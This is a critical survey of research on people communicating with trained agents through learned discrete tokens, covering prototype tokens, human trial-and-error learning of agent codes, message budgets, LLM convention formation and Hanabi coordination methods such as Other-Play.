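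### Learning a code through noise

Tucker's team first used tasks in which a small error lowers the reward only slightly. A speaker sees which landmark on a flat plane is the target, and a listener has to travel there. The closer the listener is, the higher the reward. The table gives the median score over five training runs, and scores nearer zero are better.

| Landmarks | Numbers in the channel | Noise level | Prototype tokens | One-hot tokens |
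|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, equally likely | 9 | 0.9 | −124 | −201 |
| Three, one of them rare | 9 | 0.9 | −100 | −136 |
| Nine, in three clusters | 3 | None | −60 | −96 |
| Nine, in three clusters | 9 | None | −65 | −66 |
| Nine, in three clusters | 9 | 0.5 | −100 | −132 |

In the first row, the one-hot teams seem to have learned almost nothing. The landmarks were 200 units from the listener's starting point, so if the score is the average distance over an episode, a listener could have scored about −200 by standing still. The three prototype tokens had spread into distant corners of the nine-dimensional cube, where three tokens can be up to 2.45 apart, compared with 1.41 for one-hot tokens.

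This advantage comes from the channel's spare capacity and has little to do with meaning. Strings of nine bits would have the same capacity, but the researchers compared their tokens only with one-hot and continuous messages. The result in the third row is also mostly due to capacity, because a one-hot channel of three numbers has only three tokens for nine landmarks.

In the last row, under noise, the tokens for landmarks in the same cluster moved closer together, and the clusters moved farther apart. The listener then confused neighbours more often but rarely went to the wrong cluster. The score of −100 is close to the −96 that one-hot teams earned with three tokens and no noise. The researchers explain that both kinds of team had learned to treat each cluster as a single place.

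According to the paper's appendix, the teams trained with noise but were tested without it, so the scores show which teams learned a useful code under noise, not how well a finished code withstands it. A person who types messages to an agent will rarely encounter noise on the channel. Noise in training may still help that person, because a listener that almost never receives exactly the same vector twice has to learn to respond sensibly to a region around each token. A new message that falls within such a region has some chance of working.

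### Blending two tokens

In the next task, two landmarks appeared at random positions on a square 400 units wide. One agent, the seeker, knew which landmark was the target but not where it was. The other, the observer, could see both landmarks but didn't know which was the target. Both agents could send a message at every step. The seeker had to name the target, and the observer had to reply with its location.

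With five tokens, the observer could indicate only a rough region, and plots of the seeker's paths showed it heading for a small set of places. Prototype teams scored −113.6 and one-hot teams −111.8, so the layer did not help here. Teams using continuous messages, which can express any location, scored −97.8.

The researchers then inserted messages of their own. They replaced the observer's token with a blend of two tokens $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

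$$m = (1 - \lambda)\,\alpha + \lambda\,\beta,$$

and raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They did this for every pair of tokens and averaged the seeker's final position over 20 episodes for each blend. The experimenters fixed these messages in advance, and nobody chose them in response to what the seeker did.

The seeker often ended up at a corresponding point between the two destinations. For example, if $\alpha$ alone sends it to (−100, 0) and $\beta$ to (100, 100), a blend with $\lambda = 0.3$ would send it to about (−40, 30). The changes in destination are good evidence of positive listening, because the researchers controlled the message directly. They also suggest that the seeker had learned something more like a map than a list of five separate instructions. A person might be able to use such a map to send an agent to places it has no token for.

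However, the researchers write only that this happened "often", and don't report how many pairs it worked for. The averaging may also hide what the seeker did. If it went to $\alpha$'s destination in ten episodes and to $\beta$'s in the other ten, its average position would be halfway between them, although it never went there. A plot of the end point of each episode would show whether this happened.

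The researchers did not try blends on one-hot teams, because a one-hot channel by definition carries only one-hot vectors, and half of token 1 plus half of token 2 is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). But a prototype sender can't send a blend either, and an experimenter could feed those five numbers directly into a network trained on one-hot messages. Without that test, the experiments don't show whether prototype listeners handle blends better than one-hot listeners.

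There is still reason to expect prototype tokens to help agents understand messages they have never seen. The tokens for west, centre and east can lie in a row, so a blend of west and east falls near the token for centre, which the listener knows from training. One-hot tokens are all equally far apart, so a blend of two never comes close to a third.

### Captions as messages

To test whether agents could understand people's words, the researchers used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The speaker saw one photograph and sent a message. The listener saw that photograph and one from another class, and had to choose between them. A correct choice earned 1 point. A wrong choice earned 0.75 if both photographs showed animals or both showed vehicles, and nothing otherwise.

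Each team trained without one of the animals and one of the vehicles. There were 24 possible pairs and five teams for each, making 120 teams. To connect the channel to English, the researchers used a language model that turns phrases into 768 numbers, which they compressed to three. They fixed the prototype tokens at the resulting vectors for the class names, so the layout of the tokens came from English rather than from the agents' own training. They also added 100 photographs labelled with the right message. Using 1,000 labelled photographs gave similar results.

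The captions came from 51 online workers, who described 500 photographs and produced 1,257 usable answers. Some named the class or used a synonym, such as "puppy", and others mentioned features such as "furry" or "white". At least one worker mistook a horse for an ostrich. During the test, the program picked a random caption written for a photograph of the right class, converted it into three numbers and put them on the channel. The workers had described training photographs, not the ones used in the test, so a listener might receive "white" for a brown dog. The researchers note that this probably made the captions look less informative than they were.

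The next table shows how often listeners chose the right photograph, first for familiar classes and then for new ones. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Source of the message | Prototype | Continuous | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 93%, 58% | 91%, 55% | 96%, 50% |
| Trained speaker | 93%, 66% | 91%, 68% | 96%, 69% |
| Human caption | 70%, 56% | 73%, 53% | Not possible |

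Prototype listeners did well with human captions on familiar classes, considering that they had trained on only a handful of fixed vectors. On new classes they chose correctly 56 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 0.6 points. That result is very unlikely to be luck, but it is only six points better than guessing.

Even those six may not require understanding the new word. The two new classes were always an animal and a vehicle, so a listener could succeed just by telling animals from vehicles. When the researchers sent only "animal" or "vehicle" in place of the class name, prototype listeners got 60 per cent of the new classes right, slightly more than with the name. If both new classes had been animals, such as a dog and a horse, the listeners might have done no better than chance.

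Arranging tokens by meaning can help listeners with new classes but make familiar ones harder to tell apart. The researchers designed one set of tokens by hand, with all the animals close together and all the vehicles close together. Listeners then recognised new class names 62 per cent of the time, but their accuracy on familiar names fell from 93 to 75 per cent. The graded reward had a similar but smaller effect. Removing the 0.75 points for near misses raised accuracy with captions from 70 to 76 per cent on familiar classes and lowered it from 56 to 54 per cent on new ones.

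One-hot teams have no result for captions because their channel has no equivalent for a caption's three numbers. But a designer could add a converter that sends the token for whichever of the eight familiar class names is closest to the caption, turning "truck" into "car". Trained one-hot speakers must have done something similar when they saw new photographs, since they had only familiar tokens to send, and their listeners were right 69 per cent of the time. One-hot teams with a converter might therefore have matched or beaten the prototype teams on captions.

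The workers wrote their captions before the agents acted, taking 42 seconds on average per photograph, and never saw how a listener responded. A person on a live channel could notice a wrong choice and try another word, which would probably help. But that person would also have to keep up with the agents, whereas each round of this game consisted of one message and one choice.

### People reading unlabelled tokens

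The researchers also reversed the roles and asked people to interpret the agents' tokens. They trained five new teams on all ten classes, using messages of two numbers so that each token could be plotted on a flat map. An extra training signal pushed the speaker to use a different token for each class, because agents struggle to learn that from reward alone. The training did not specify where on the map each token should go.

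Each participant saw a map with eight labelled tokens and one unlabelled one, along with two photographs from the unlabelled classes, and chose the photograph that the unlabelled token most likely meant. They chose correctly 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 66 per cent when the map was made from the language model's vectors for the class names, each compressed to two numbers. If the two maps were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time (p = .073), so it was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

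Participants were right 76, 70, 79 and 74 per cent of the time with four of the teams, but only 49 per cent with the fifth. That team had failed to reach a high reward in training, and its animal and vehicle tokens were mixed together. When that team is excluded, the advantage over the language model's map becomes highly significant (p < .0001).

A designer could sensibly discard a team that trained badly, but the researchers looked for the fault after seeing the participants' answers. Both calculations also treat the 2,093 answers as independent, although they came from 253 people and concerned only five trained layouts and one language-model layout. Even the four good teams differed by up to nine points, more than twice the gap between the two kinds of map, so five more teams could easily have produced a different result.

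The questions were also fairly easy. Each one again contrasted an animal with a vehicle, so participants only needed to see which group the unlabelled token was closer to. They took about 59 seconds per answer, which is far too long for agents that act several times a second, although someone who had studied the map could presumably answer faster.

The labels also mattered a good deal. Arranging tokens by meaning limits the freedom to swap symbolic tokens that *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) describes, because related tokens have to stay close together. But a team could still flip the whole map or swap the animal and vehicle regions without losing anything, so a person who meets a new team needs some labelled tokens to work out how its map is laid out.

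People can often understand a language model's messages without a map. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people tried to identify which of ten flag images a GPT model's message described. They were right 85 per cent of the time with ordinary descriptions of up to five words. This fell to 43 per cent when the model used a one-word code meant to be efficient, and to 31 per cent with a five-word code meant to be covert. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The people had no training in either code, so they could only look for ordinary English meanings in them.

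### From prototypes to codebooks

*Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, a 2022 follow-up by Tucker, Levy and colleagues, casts doubt on how much the prototype layer contributes. Instead of choosing an index, the network computes a point and sends the nearest vector in a stored codebook. Training also rewards the speaker for messages from which another network can reconstruct what the speaker saw, and penalises it for using more bits than necessary.

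They compared the codebook with the older layer on two of the same navigation tasks and gave all the teams the same additional training goals. At any level of complexity, the codebook teams earned more reward. Teams with the prototype layer performed much like one-hot teams. Expanding the vocabulary from 9 to 100 tokens brought the codebook teams close to the performance of teams using continuous messages, but it helped the prototype and one-hot teams far less.

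Tucker and colleagues also had agents name colours, and compared the results with colour vocabularies from 110 human languages. Agents that balanced reward, informativeness and complexity divided the colours much as people do. Their average dissimilarity from human languages was 0.16, compared with 0.42 for agents trained only to maximise reward. One-hot agents with the same balanced goals also scored 0.16, so the human-like categories came from the training goals and did not require tokens arranged by meaning. The researchers left experiments with people to future work. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, Tucker et al. (2022) paired codebook listeners with simulated English speakers. Making the codes more complex helped these pairs only until the codes were about as complex as English.

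Codebooks have since become a common way to produce discrete messages. In *VQEL* (2025), the sender picks the nearest stored vector several times in a row to build a message of several tokens. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) uses 16 vectors, so each message takes four bits, and gives a rough dictionary. Tokens 1 to 4 mostly accompany the discovery of a target, 5 to 8 the avoidance of obstacles, 9 to 12 requests for coordination and 13 to 16 status updates. (The numbers themselves have no meaning, so the researchers probably renumbered the tokens to make the groups so tidy.)

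A person could begin with a dictionary like this, but it covers only what senders signal, not how receivers respond to each token.

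## People learning the agents' tokens by trial and error

A person can also learn what an agent's tokens do by sending them and watching what happens. Karten and colleagues tested this in 2022 with people recruited online and published the work in a journal in December 2023. In one experiment, Parent and Lost Child, people had to discover the meanings of nine tokens while using them. In the other, Traffic Junction, software translated the tokens for the person, and the researchers varied how often the agents sent messages. Karten's master's thesis, *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams* (2023), reports the same results.

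### Nine tokens for 81 cells

In Parent and Lost Child, a parent searches a nine-by-nine grid for a child but can see only the cells nearby. The child sends a token to help. Two agents first learned a code for this in self-play, using prototype tokens.

The trained child used only nine tokens for the 81 cells, so each token covered about nine cells on average. Identifying one cell exactly takes $\log_2 81 \approx 6.3$ bits, but one of nine tokens carries at most $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits, so even a parent that understands the token perfectly has to search a patch of the grid once it gets there.

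Karten and colleagues worked out what the tokens meant by recording where the child was each time it sent one. Each token corresponded to a distinct patch of the grid, and tokens with nearby vectors tended to correspond to nearby patches. The distance between two tokens' vectors accounted for about half of the variation in the distance between their patches ($r^2 \approx 0.5$). So someone who knows that token 4 means the north-east corner can reasonably guess that a token with a nearby vector means somewhere in the north-east, but the guess will sometimes be wrong.

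Agents that trained with one-hot tokens also learned to report places, but the distances between their tokens gave no clue to those places. Karten and colleagues give this as $r^2 = 0$. (Strictly, the correlation is undefined, because the distance between one-hot tokens never varies.)

### Turning the tokens into buttons

People can't easily compare long lists of numbers, so the researchers displayed the tokens as numbered buttons on a flat panel. They placed the buttons by principal component analysis, or PCA. This method finds the direction $u_1$ along which the tokens differ most, and then the direction $u_2$, at right angles to it, along which they differ most. A token $t$ gets the position

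$$x = (t - \bar{t}) \cdot u_1, \qquad y = (t - \bar{t}) \cdot u_2,$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average of all the tokens. The panel is like a shadow of the tokens on a wall. It loses some of the detail, but tokens that are far apart on the panel really are far apart as vectors, which a t-SNE map doesn't guarantee.

The panel's layout comes from PCA, whose directions are unrelated to north and south, so it doesn't match the layout of the grid. For example, two of the buttons near the bottom right stood for places near the top of the grid. A person who read the panel as an ordinary map would send the parent the wrong way at first, and would have to work out from a few examples how the layout was turned or flipped.

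The control group saw buttons in the same positions, but theirs stood for one-hot tokens. The researchers shuffled the tokens among the buttons for each participant, so a button's position gave no clue to its meaning.

### One token, then a replay

Each participant played 20 trials as the child and 20 as the parent, always with a trained agent as partner. The order of the roles varied. Half of the participants had prototype tokens and half had one-hot tokens, and nobody told them what any token meant. A trial ended when the parent reached the child or after 20 steps.

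When the person was the child, a trial went as follows:

1. The parent and the child appear at random places on the grid.
2. The person picks one button, and the agent playing the parent receives that token. The person can't change it until the next trial.
3. The agent searches for the child.
4. The person watches a replay of the agent's whole path and judges whether the token helped.

Suppose the child is in the south-west and the person picks button 4. The replay shows the agent searching the north-east, so the person learns that button 4 means north-east. With prototype tokens, they can also infer that the buttons around 4 probably mean places in the same part of the grid, while with one-hot tokens they learn only that the other eight buttons mean something else.

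When the person was the parent, the agent's token stayed highlighted on the panel throughout the trial, and the person searched with the arrow keys.

The person sent one message per trial, so if the agent walked in the wrong direction, the person could only remember the mistake for the next trial. This design suits a study of learning because each replay shows the effect of a single token. But it leaves out much of what makes real-time instruction useful, such as trying another token when the first one fails.

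### Better sending, not better receiving

Karten and colleagues recruited 106 people and removed 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check. The table shows the average number of steps the parent took, so lower numbers are better. The middle row can be calculated from the other two if both roles contributed equally to the overall average.

| Role of the person | Prototype tokens | One-hot tokens |
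|---|---|---|
| Child, sending the token | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| Parent, receiving the token | about 12.4 | about 12.7 |
| Both roles together | 12.74 | 13.64 |

The overall difference of 0.9 steps was statistically significant (p = .017), and nearly all of it came from the trials in which the person sent the token, where the gap was about a step and a half (p = .001). That gap was large relative to how much participants differed from each other. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, a random participant with prototype tokens would beat a random one with one-hot tokens about 72 per cent of the time. When the person received the token, the difference was not significant.

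The researchers explain this by a difference in how people and trained agents search. A person who gets a token they don't understand keeps exploring, while an agent tends to act on the token it receives. During training the agent met only tokens from a partner that had learned the same code, so little in its training rewarded recovering from a wrong one. A mistake by a human sender therefore probably does more harm than a mistake by a human receiver, so a layout that prevents mistakes helps the sender more. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to instruct trained agents, since the tokens helped most when the human was sending.

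But even the better teams were far from efficient. Two random cells on a nine-by-nine grid are about six steps apart on average, if each step is to one of the four neighbouring cells. A parent that understood its token might need a few more steps to search a patch at the end. The teams in the study took about 13. Karten and colleagues don't give a score for parents that received random tokens or none, so it is hard to tell how much of the possible benefit people obtained.

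### Faster, but no better

Participants decided faster as the trials went on. The correlation between trial number and reaction time was −.17 when the person played the child and −.24 when the person played the parent. Among those playing the child, it was −.24 with prototype tokens and −.08 with one-hot tokens. Karten and colleagues take this as evidence that people were learning the code and learned the prototype tokens faster.

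People chose faster, but the researchers did not directly observe a learning effect in the teams' performance, so there was no clear sign that the parent found the child sooner.

That makes the reaction times harder to interpret. People get faster at almost any repeated task as they get used to the screen and the keys. Some may also have given up working out the meanings and started guessing. The difference between the two groups is better evidence, because both had the same number of buttons in the same places. Even so, a correlation of −.24 means practice accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in reaction times.

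The prototype group did better, yet showed no clear improvement with practice over the 20 trials. People may have learned the rough layout within the first few trials, too early to produce a trend across all 20. Random starting positions also make some trials much longer than others, which could hide a modest improvement.

Another possible reason is that mistakes are less harmful on the prototype panel. Someone who presses the button next to the right one still sends the agent to a patch near the child, while with shuffled buttons the same mistake could send it anywhere. A person could therefore benefit from the prototype panel with only a vague idea of the nine meanings.

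Twenty trials are also very few. A participant playing the child would have used almost half of them just to try each of the nine tokens once. A participant playing the parent would see about eight of the tokens if all nine were equally common, and most only two or three times. Over several hundred trials, the one-hot group might have memorised its nine buttons and caught up. The experiment therefore supports prototype tokens for people who have just joined a team, but not necessarily for people working with the same agents for months.

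### The tokens or the panel?

Participants saw only numbered buttons, not the vectors, and the conditions differed for them in whether the buttons' positions meant anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a meaningful layout helps people, but weaker evidence that the agents need prototype tokens.

A designer could also give one-hot tokens a meaningful layout. The researchers already knew where the child was when it sent each token, so they could have put each one-hot button at the average location for its token. The panel would then have lined up with the grid. This might have worked better than the prototype panel, because people wouldn't have had to work out how the prototype panel was rotated. Printing a small picture of the matching patch on each button would have removed most of the need to learn.

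Prototype tokens still have an advantage when nobody has such records, because their layout comes from the vectors alone. They may also help the agent respond more sensibly to tokens it has rarely received. Neither advantage applied in this experiment, because the researchers had the records and people could send only the nine familiar tokens.

A fairer comparison would have included a third group with one-hot tokens on a panel arranged by meaning. If that group had matched the prototype group, the layout would explain the difference between the original two groups. It would also help to know how well each kind of agent did with a trained partner, because if the two groups had separately trained agents, a small part of the 1.45 steps might reflect the agents' skill rather than the people's learning.

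### Teaching agents to send less

For the traffic experiment, Karten and colleagues needed agents that would stay silent most of the time. They gave each agent a gate, a part of the network that controls whether it sends a message at each step. The agent sends its token when the gate is open and zeros when it is closed. Each receiver averages the messages from the other agents and feeds the result into its internal memory.

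Agents that have to learn a code while also learning to send fewer messages often end up with no code. The researchers therefore trained their agents in three stages. At first, the gate was always open. Next, the agents controlled the gate but earned extra reward for sending, so that they wouldn't immediately stop. Once the agents had mastered this, the researchers imposed a communication budget $b$, the fraction of steps on which an agent should send a message.

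The training compares the budget with the fraction $c$ of steps on which the agent has actually sent something:

$$R_P = \begin{cases} \dfrac{b - c}{b} & \text{if } c \le b \\[2ex] \dfrac{b - c}{1 - b} & \text{if } c > b. \end{cases}$$

This number is 0 when the agent is exactly on budget, 1 when it never sends and −1 when it always does. With a budget of 0.5, an agent that sends on 75 per cent of steps gets −0.5. The training also uses the number's most recent change and its running total. Engineers use the same combination in thermostats and cruise control, where reacting only to the present error can make the system overshoot. As printed, the signs in the equations would reward agents for exceeding the budget, which is presumably a mistake. The method worked only for a narrow range of settings.

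The agents had a null token that conveyed nothing, and the researchers could block at least 30 per cent of messages without harm. Cars tended to signal their presence when they entered the junction and then send messages only at important points. Each agent had a memory, so it could use a message long after receiving it.

### Driving with a ghost agent

In Traffic Junction, cars cross a two-lane junction along fixed routes. On each step, a car can go forward or brake. The cars can't see each other, so they have to use messages to avoid collisions. In each trial, a person controlled one car for 40 steps, joining five to nine trained agents that were already driving.

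A program that the researchers call a "ghost" agent translated the tokens, so the person did not have to learn them. When a token arrived, the ghost converted it into a probability for each cell, based on where cars had been when they sent that token. It then drew caution triangles where another car might be. A token could mean several places, so if cars had sent token 3 from one cell in 60 per cent of cases and from another in 40 per cent, the display would have had to show both.

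The ghost also sent messages for the person, who only chose whether to go or brake, so people in this experiment never instructed the agents. They received information in a form they could understand without knowing the code. Karten and colleagues chose this design so that they could study how often agents should send messages without first teaching people the code. Because of this design, the traffic results can't show that people understood the agents' tokens.

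A ghost could be a practical way to use a learned code, but it can convey only the meanings its makers have found in the tokens, which in this case were mainly locations. The agents sent the same token whether they were about to go or to brake. This worked because every car ran the same network, so each could learn what a car in a given position was likely to do next. A human driver doesn't follow that network, so even if the ghost reported the driver's position correctly, the other cars might expect the driver to go when the driver was about to brake. To fix this, a designer would have to train the agents with more varied partners or extend the code to signal the next move.

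### Fewer messages, better driving

The researchers recruited 142 people and excluded 16 who did not finish. The remaining 126 each played about 20 trials with one of three budgets. The last column of the table gives the success rate of agent-only teams in a version of the junction that also lasts 40 steps. Those teams played under different conditions, so the trend in that column is more informative than the rates themselves.

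| Message budget | People who got through | Average progress | Reaction time | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of steps | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s | 93.1% |
| 50% of steps | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s | 94.7% |
| Every step | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s | 95.9% |

People did best with the 50 per cent budget and worst when the agents sent messages at every step, whereas the agents alone did slightly better with more messages. An agent can process a new message at every step without extra effort, but a person has to look at the triangles, decide which ones matter and act.

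The gain from 74.6 to 80.1 per cent was modest, about one extra successful trial in 18. The 30 and 50 per cent budgets differed by only one point, so the results don't show which frequency is best.

The frequency also may not have caused the gain. The agents trained separately for each budget, so people in the three groups drove among cars with different policies and different codes. For example, the codes differed in how distances between tokens related to distances on the grid. The agents' own scores are no evidence that those with smaller budgets drove better, but people may have found those agents easier to predict. Using one trained team for everyone and hiding some of its messages from the person's display would separate the effect of frequency from that of the code.

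An earlier study described in Karten's thesis found that people and agents worked better together when they shared beliefs and goals but sent few messages. Its agents were much simpler and chose from goals that the designers had written. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) suggests that communicating less isn't always better. It compared all-human teams with teams that included an AI pilot, which sent longer and more frequent messages than its human partners. As the task got harder, communication increased slightly in the all-human teams but decreased in the mixed ones, and this decrease may have contributed to lower performance. Perhaps people benefit when an agent leaves out messages they don't need, but not when they themselves stop telling the team what they are doing.

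### Is the evidence strong enough?

Karten and colleagues report that success depended significantly on the budget ($\chi^2 = 7.28$, p = .026). Their test treats the 2,408 trials as if each came from a different person, but they came from 126 people. Nineteen trials by one careful driver contain less information than one trial each by 19 drivers.

Surveys face the same problem when they sample patients from the same medical practices. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that ignoring the grouping generally makes p values too small. A common measure of the problem, which *Autonomy support, basic needs satisfaction, and involvement in physical education* applies to pupils in the same school classes, is the design effect:

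$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per person, and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's trials are, from 0 (no more alike than trials by different people) to 1 (identical). Dividing the test statistic by $D$ gives a rough correction.

Here $m$ is about 19.1, so $D = 1 + 18.1\rho$. Once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.012, the statistic falls below 5.99 and the result is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. If $\rho$ were 0.05, which would still mean that drivers differed very little in skill, $D$ would be 1.9 and the p value about .15.

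The reaction times have a similar weakness. Karten and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the budgets (p = .001), but a $\rho$ of about 0.08 would make it non-significant. The true value is probably well above that, because some people consistently press keys much faster than others. The messages may still have affected people's driving and reaction times, but the published tests don't establish this. An analysis with one average per person, or a model that allows for differences between people, would be a better test.

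The main result of Parent and Lost Child, the 0.9-step difference, doesn't have this problem. Its test used one set of averages for each of the 76 participants, so the p value of .017 already accounts for each person playing many trials. The benefit of the meaningful panel is therefore much better supported than the other main finding, the benefit of sending fewer messages.

### A U, not an inverted U

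Karten and colleagues use reaction time to measure mental workload and conclude that workload followed an inverted U, highest in the middle. But the reaction times were lowest in the middle, at 1.16, 0.98 and 1.12 seconds. Karten's thesis also uses the phrase "inverted U".

This seems to be only a mistake in wording. The researchers' explanation fits a U, because very frequent messages overload people and very rare ones force them to remember where the other cars were. The success rates do form an inverted U, which may be where the phrase came from. However, three points reveal little about the shape of a curve, especially with this much uncertainty around them.

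Reaction time is also an ambiguous measure of workload. A person may take longer because the display is confusing, or because it contains useful information worth studying. Someone who has stopped paying attention will respond very quickly. A questionnaire, or a second task done at the same time, would help distinguish between these cases.

The times do give an idea of how fast such a game could run. With the triangles on the screen, people needed about a second to choose between going and braking, so they spent about 40 seconds deciding over 40 steps. They had only two possible moves and no tokens to interpret or choose, so sending an instruction at every step would probably take longer.

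### Partners who can change the code

The agents in both experiments had finished training, so only the person could adapt. A language model can adapt during the interaction by using the earlier exchanges in its prompt. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a person and such a model share an artificial language. People played a guessing game with other people, models with other models, and people with models. In all three conditions, the players developed vocabularies that allowed reliable communication.

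Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that people did much worse with the language model GPT-5 than with each other when they used ordinary English. Partners took turns describing ten abstract figures for each other to identify, and repeated this over five blocks.

| Pair | Correct in the first block | Correct in the last block |
|---|---|---|
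| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

People could develop a code with other people, and GPT-5 could develop one with another GPT-5. People soon used short comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 preferred long geometric descriptions. When the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons too, its messages became about as short as people's, but people paired with GPT-5 still made many more mistakes than people paired with each other. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways and be willing to reuse each other's words.

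Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, found that pairs of the same model shortened their repeated descriptions a great deal when the prompt explicitly told them to, but only slightly when it asked them to be concise and informative. The study included no human participants, so a shorter code that worked for two copies of one model might still confuse a human partner.

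A trained policy will never adapt to the person's way of describing things, no matter how many misunderstandings occur. But its code also stays fixed, so whatever the person learns from a replay remains useful. If button 4 sends the parent to the north-east today, it will do the same tomorrow. With a partner that adapts, the person has to keep checking that both still mean the same thing.

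## Giving hints to trained partners in the card game Hanabi

In the systems described so far, a person first had to find out what the agents' messages meant. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the rules give every message a literal meaning that both players know from the start, and they forbid false messages. People and trained agents still misunderstand each other, because a player can read more into a message than its literal meaning.

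### What a hint tells the partner

Hanabi's deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for each card they place, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards and sees the partner's cards but never their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

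- **Play a card.** If the card doesn't extend its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The third loss ends the game.
- **Discard a card.** This earns back one hint token.
- **Give a hint.** This costs one of eight shared hint tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points to every card in the partner's hand that matches.

A person can therefore choose from at most ten messages, five colours and five ranks. Players take turns without a time limit, so the game tests whether the partners understand each other but not whether a person can send messages fast enough.

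Suppose the only cards on the table are the blue 1 and blue 2. The agent holds, from left to right, a green 4, a yellow 2, a blue 3, a red 5 and a purple 3. The person wants it to play the blue 3, so they say "blue" and point to the third card. The agent now knows that this card is blue and that the other four are not. If the person holds no blue cards and nobody has discarded one, there are eight blue cards the agent can't see, and two are 3s. Based only on the literal content of the hint, playing the third card has a 25 per cent chance of success. The person could make success certain by also hinting "3", but that would use a second token.

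An experienced human partner would probably play the blue card at once, because there is little other reason to point it out now. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) explains that because hints are scarce, players try to get as much use as possible out of each one, and their partners try to infer the intention behind it. The partners can then play cards whose colour or rank they don't know.

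Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people rely on such inferences. For each card that someone played, they computed $\hat p_i$, the probability that the play would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtracted the actual failure rate:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i,$$

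where $y_i$ is 1 if play $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. They prove that this gap tends to zero over many games if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. (The proof assumes a fair shuffle and a player who uses only what happened in the game.)

If hints are taken only literally, the cards that people played in 425 online games had an average risk of failing of 31.4 per cent, but only 5.3 per cent of the plays failed. Always playing the card that was safest on this literal reading would have failed on 15.6 per cent of the same turns. The literal meaning of the hints is therefore far from enough to explain how well people played. The games came from a website whose community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

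### A private code on top of the rules

Agents that train by self-play also develop conventions, but self-play doesn't favor ones that a person would guess. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives a simple example: hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls such arbitrary conventions "handshakes".

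If the agent in the example had learned this code, it would respond to "blue" by playing its green 4. There is no green stack yet, so the team would lose a life, even though the person's hint was true and any experienced player would have understood it. The agent would be doing what had earned reward in training, where its partner said "blue" only when the first card was playable. The person would see the agent receive a hint about one card and play another, and could not tell from this one mistake what rule it was following.

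Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found such codes in trained agents. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with separately trained ones. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had reported a similar drop to just above zero for two earlier learning methods.

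### Training against arbitrary labels

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a change to self-play that discourages these codes. They illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, and two that trained separately match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score much higher by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out without having trained together.

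The colours in Hanabi are like the nine identical levers. If we swap all the blue cards with all the red ones, the game is unchanged. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts $5! = 120$ ways to relabel the five colours. Other-Play looks for the policy that scores best on average when the partner's colours are in a random order:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

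Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, $J$ is their expected score, $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy with its colours relabelled.

Each agent gets its own random relabelling of the colours at the start of every training game. When one agent says "blue", the other might receive "red", and the cards hinted at count as red under its labels. The hint is still accurate because the relabelling applies to both hints and cards. But the rule "blue means play your first card" now works in only one game in five, when the partner happens to receive the hint as blue. The agents score higher by using hints in ways that don't depend on which colour they name.

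This doesn't prevent other private codes. The agents can still attach arbitrary meanings to ranks, which Other-Play doesn't shuffle because a 1 and a 2 have different roles in the game. They can also give every colour hint the same arbitrary meaning. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Cui and colleagues raise a different objection, that the designer has to tell the algorithm which labels are interchangeable, which can be very hard to find out in other environments. They got competitive results without that information by training a ladder of agents, each learning to play with the level below. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead extends Other-Play to equivalences beyond relabelling.

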